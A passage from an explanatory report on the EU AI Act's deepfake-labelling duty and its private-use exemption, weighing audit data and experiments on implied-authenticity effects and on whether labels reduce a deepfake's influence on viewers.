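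### How much the exemption contributes

Of the 43 deepfakes on risk topics, 29 had no platform label. The researchers did not record whether the people posting were private individuals or professionals, so it is unclear how many of the missing labels were due to the private-use exemption. The posters may have included hobbyists whom the AI Act exempts, businesses that broke the rule, or people who had copied the video from somebody else and so had no duty to label it.

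Many of the unlabelled deepfakes in the audit were also probably made before anyone had a legal duty to label them. The duty applies only to deepfakes made since 2 August 2026. The audit took place at the end of that month but included posts from as early as August 2023, and 60% of the TikTok posts dated from before July 2026.

To isolate the effect of the exemption, researchers would need to know when someone made each deepfake, whether that person earned money from it, and whether the file still had a mark when it reached the platform. Platforms have some of this information, such as payment records and the original upload. But the data they officially provide to researchers does not even include AI labels, so the audit had to collect posts through automated browsing.

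The evidence on the three causes is therefore uneven. Platform failure is well supported, because platforms missed marks that researchers knew were there. There is also good evidence that platforms remove marks after upload, but only indirect evidence that chat apps do. The exemption is a legal rule, but no one has measured its effect.

Still, the way the rules fit together suggests that the exemption does the most damage where marks are least reliable, which may include the chats that private people use to share their clips. The tool has to mark Ana's clip whether she is a private user or a freelancer, but only as a freelancer would she also have to add a visible label, which could serve as a backup if the mark were lost.

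### Whether viewers trust unlabelled content more

Labelling some AI content could make unlabelled AI content more convincing, because viewers may assume that a platform would have labelled a fake. This idea comes from research on fact-checking, in which Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines slightly increased belief in unflagged headlines. They called this the "implied truth" effect. In their first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the flagged headlines by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in the others by about 0.01.

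In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested the same idea with AI-generated images. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. One group saw no labels. Each person in the other two groups saw a label on three of the six AI images. The label read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other.

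The "AI-generated" label reduced the perceived authenticity of images that carried it by about 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers varied). The "Misleading" label had almost the same effect. Seeing labels also made people trust *unlabelled* images slightly more, by 0.019 points or 0.057 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect on labelled images.

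That increase may not be a bad thing, because trusting real photographs more is a benefit of labelling. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed the two kinds of image separately, trust rose by 0.024 points for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance. But the experiment was too small to show whether the two effects differ, and only four participants were 65 or older.

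By a rough calculation, labels would make AI images less convincing on average once platforms labelled more than about 17% of them, even if unlabelled AI images gained the full 0.019 points. The August audit found that platforms labelled 33% of deepfakes on risk topics, so labelling would still do more good than harm by this measure. The calculation assumes that the effects stay the same however many images are labelled, which may be wrong, since people could trust unlabelled images more as labels become common. The benefits and harms also fall on different people, since viewers of labelled deepfakes get a warning while Ana's neighbours may find her unlabelled clip slightly more believable.

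Other experiments had mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments on political news posts with 11,044 people in total, far more than the German study. Labelling only some of the content again made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. But Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. Their explanation is that seeing labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

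The effect is therefore probably real in some settings, but small. It is a reason to improve label coverage rather than give up labels, and only a modest argument against the private-use exemption. Even without the exemption, unlabelled content would remain common as long as marks get lost and platforms miss them.

### Using labels to judge whether a claim is true

People may also read a label as a judgment of the message, although it only describes the image's origin. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people from the EU and the United States. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half included both true and false claims. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some wrong or missing labels.

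Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images slightly more often, 84.9% of the time compared with 82.1% without labels. But the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group without labels.

The result for human-made photographs is concerning because Chrysidis and colleagues found that most misleading pictures on X were genuine but had false captions. If viewers learn to treat an AI label as a sign of falsehood, they may become less careful with these pictures. A real photograph taken last winter of the closed swimming pool, with a caption claiming that it closed today, would need no AI label and could mislead the parents as easily as Ana's clip.

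Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held focus groups, in which many people said that wrong or missing labels would make them lose confidence in the system. A few said they would lose trust faster if an *obvious* AI image had no label. The exemption could therefore reduce trust in labelling. When a private person lawfully posts an obvious fake without a label, viewers who don't know about the exemption may conclude that the system has failed.

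### Whether a label stops a deepfake from influencing people

Ending the exemption would help viewers only if labels changed what they believed. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, with three experiments of 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake. All participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

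In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, while those who saw it with a warning averaged 0.62. A comparison group, who watched a version in which background noise covered the confession, averaged −0.29. By this measure, the warning removed about 60% of the deepfake's influence. The first experiment found a similar gap of 1.27 points (0.96 standard deviations) between people who saw the deepfake with a warning and the comparison group.

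The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Among viewers who received no warning, 88% believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who were warned. Across the experiments, about half of the people who were warned and said they knew the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

These results may not fully carry over to Ana's clip. The characters were fictional, so a participant could reasonably have thought that Carter was guilty within the story even if the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out this kind of explanation. Participants also had no other information, whereas the parents could phone the swimming pool. On the other hand, the warning was much harder to miss than a small label in the corner of a post, so a real label might have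 less effect.

The second experiment also included a general reminder that deepfakes exist. It reduced belief in Carter's guilt almost as much as the specific warning did, but it didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also reduced belief in the *real* version of the confession, so Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. A platform that tried to make up for missing labels by reminding everyone that any video might be fake could weaken trust in genuine footage.

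Labels seem to have even less effect on written arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans to read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

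This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and a reasonable argument does not become worse because an AI wrote it. A deepfake of the mayor is different because its effect depends on viewers falsely believing that he spoke. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the AI Act's labelling duty for text than about its duty for deepfakes.

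Other studies of text found that labels do affect how accurate it seems. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a probability sample of British adults, reports that a label made an article seem less accurate but had few wider effects. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use made correct science texts less credible. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that disclosure made false texts more credible.

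A label could therefore hurt a private person who uses AI to say something true. If Ana made an AI video to tell her neighbours that the pool really was closing, the label might lead some of them to dismiss the video and go to the pool after it had closed. A label that specifies which part is artificial, such as "real announcement, AI-generated voice", might avoid this better than one that only mentions AI.
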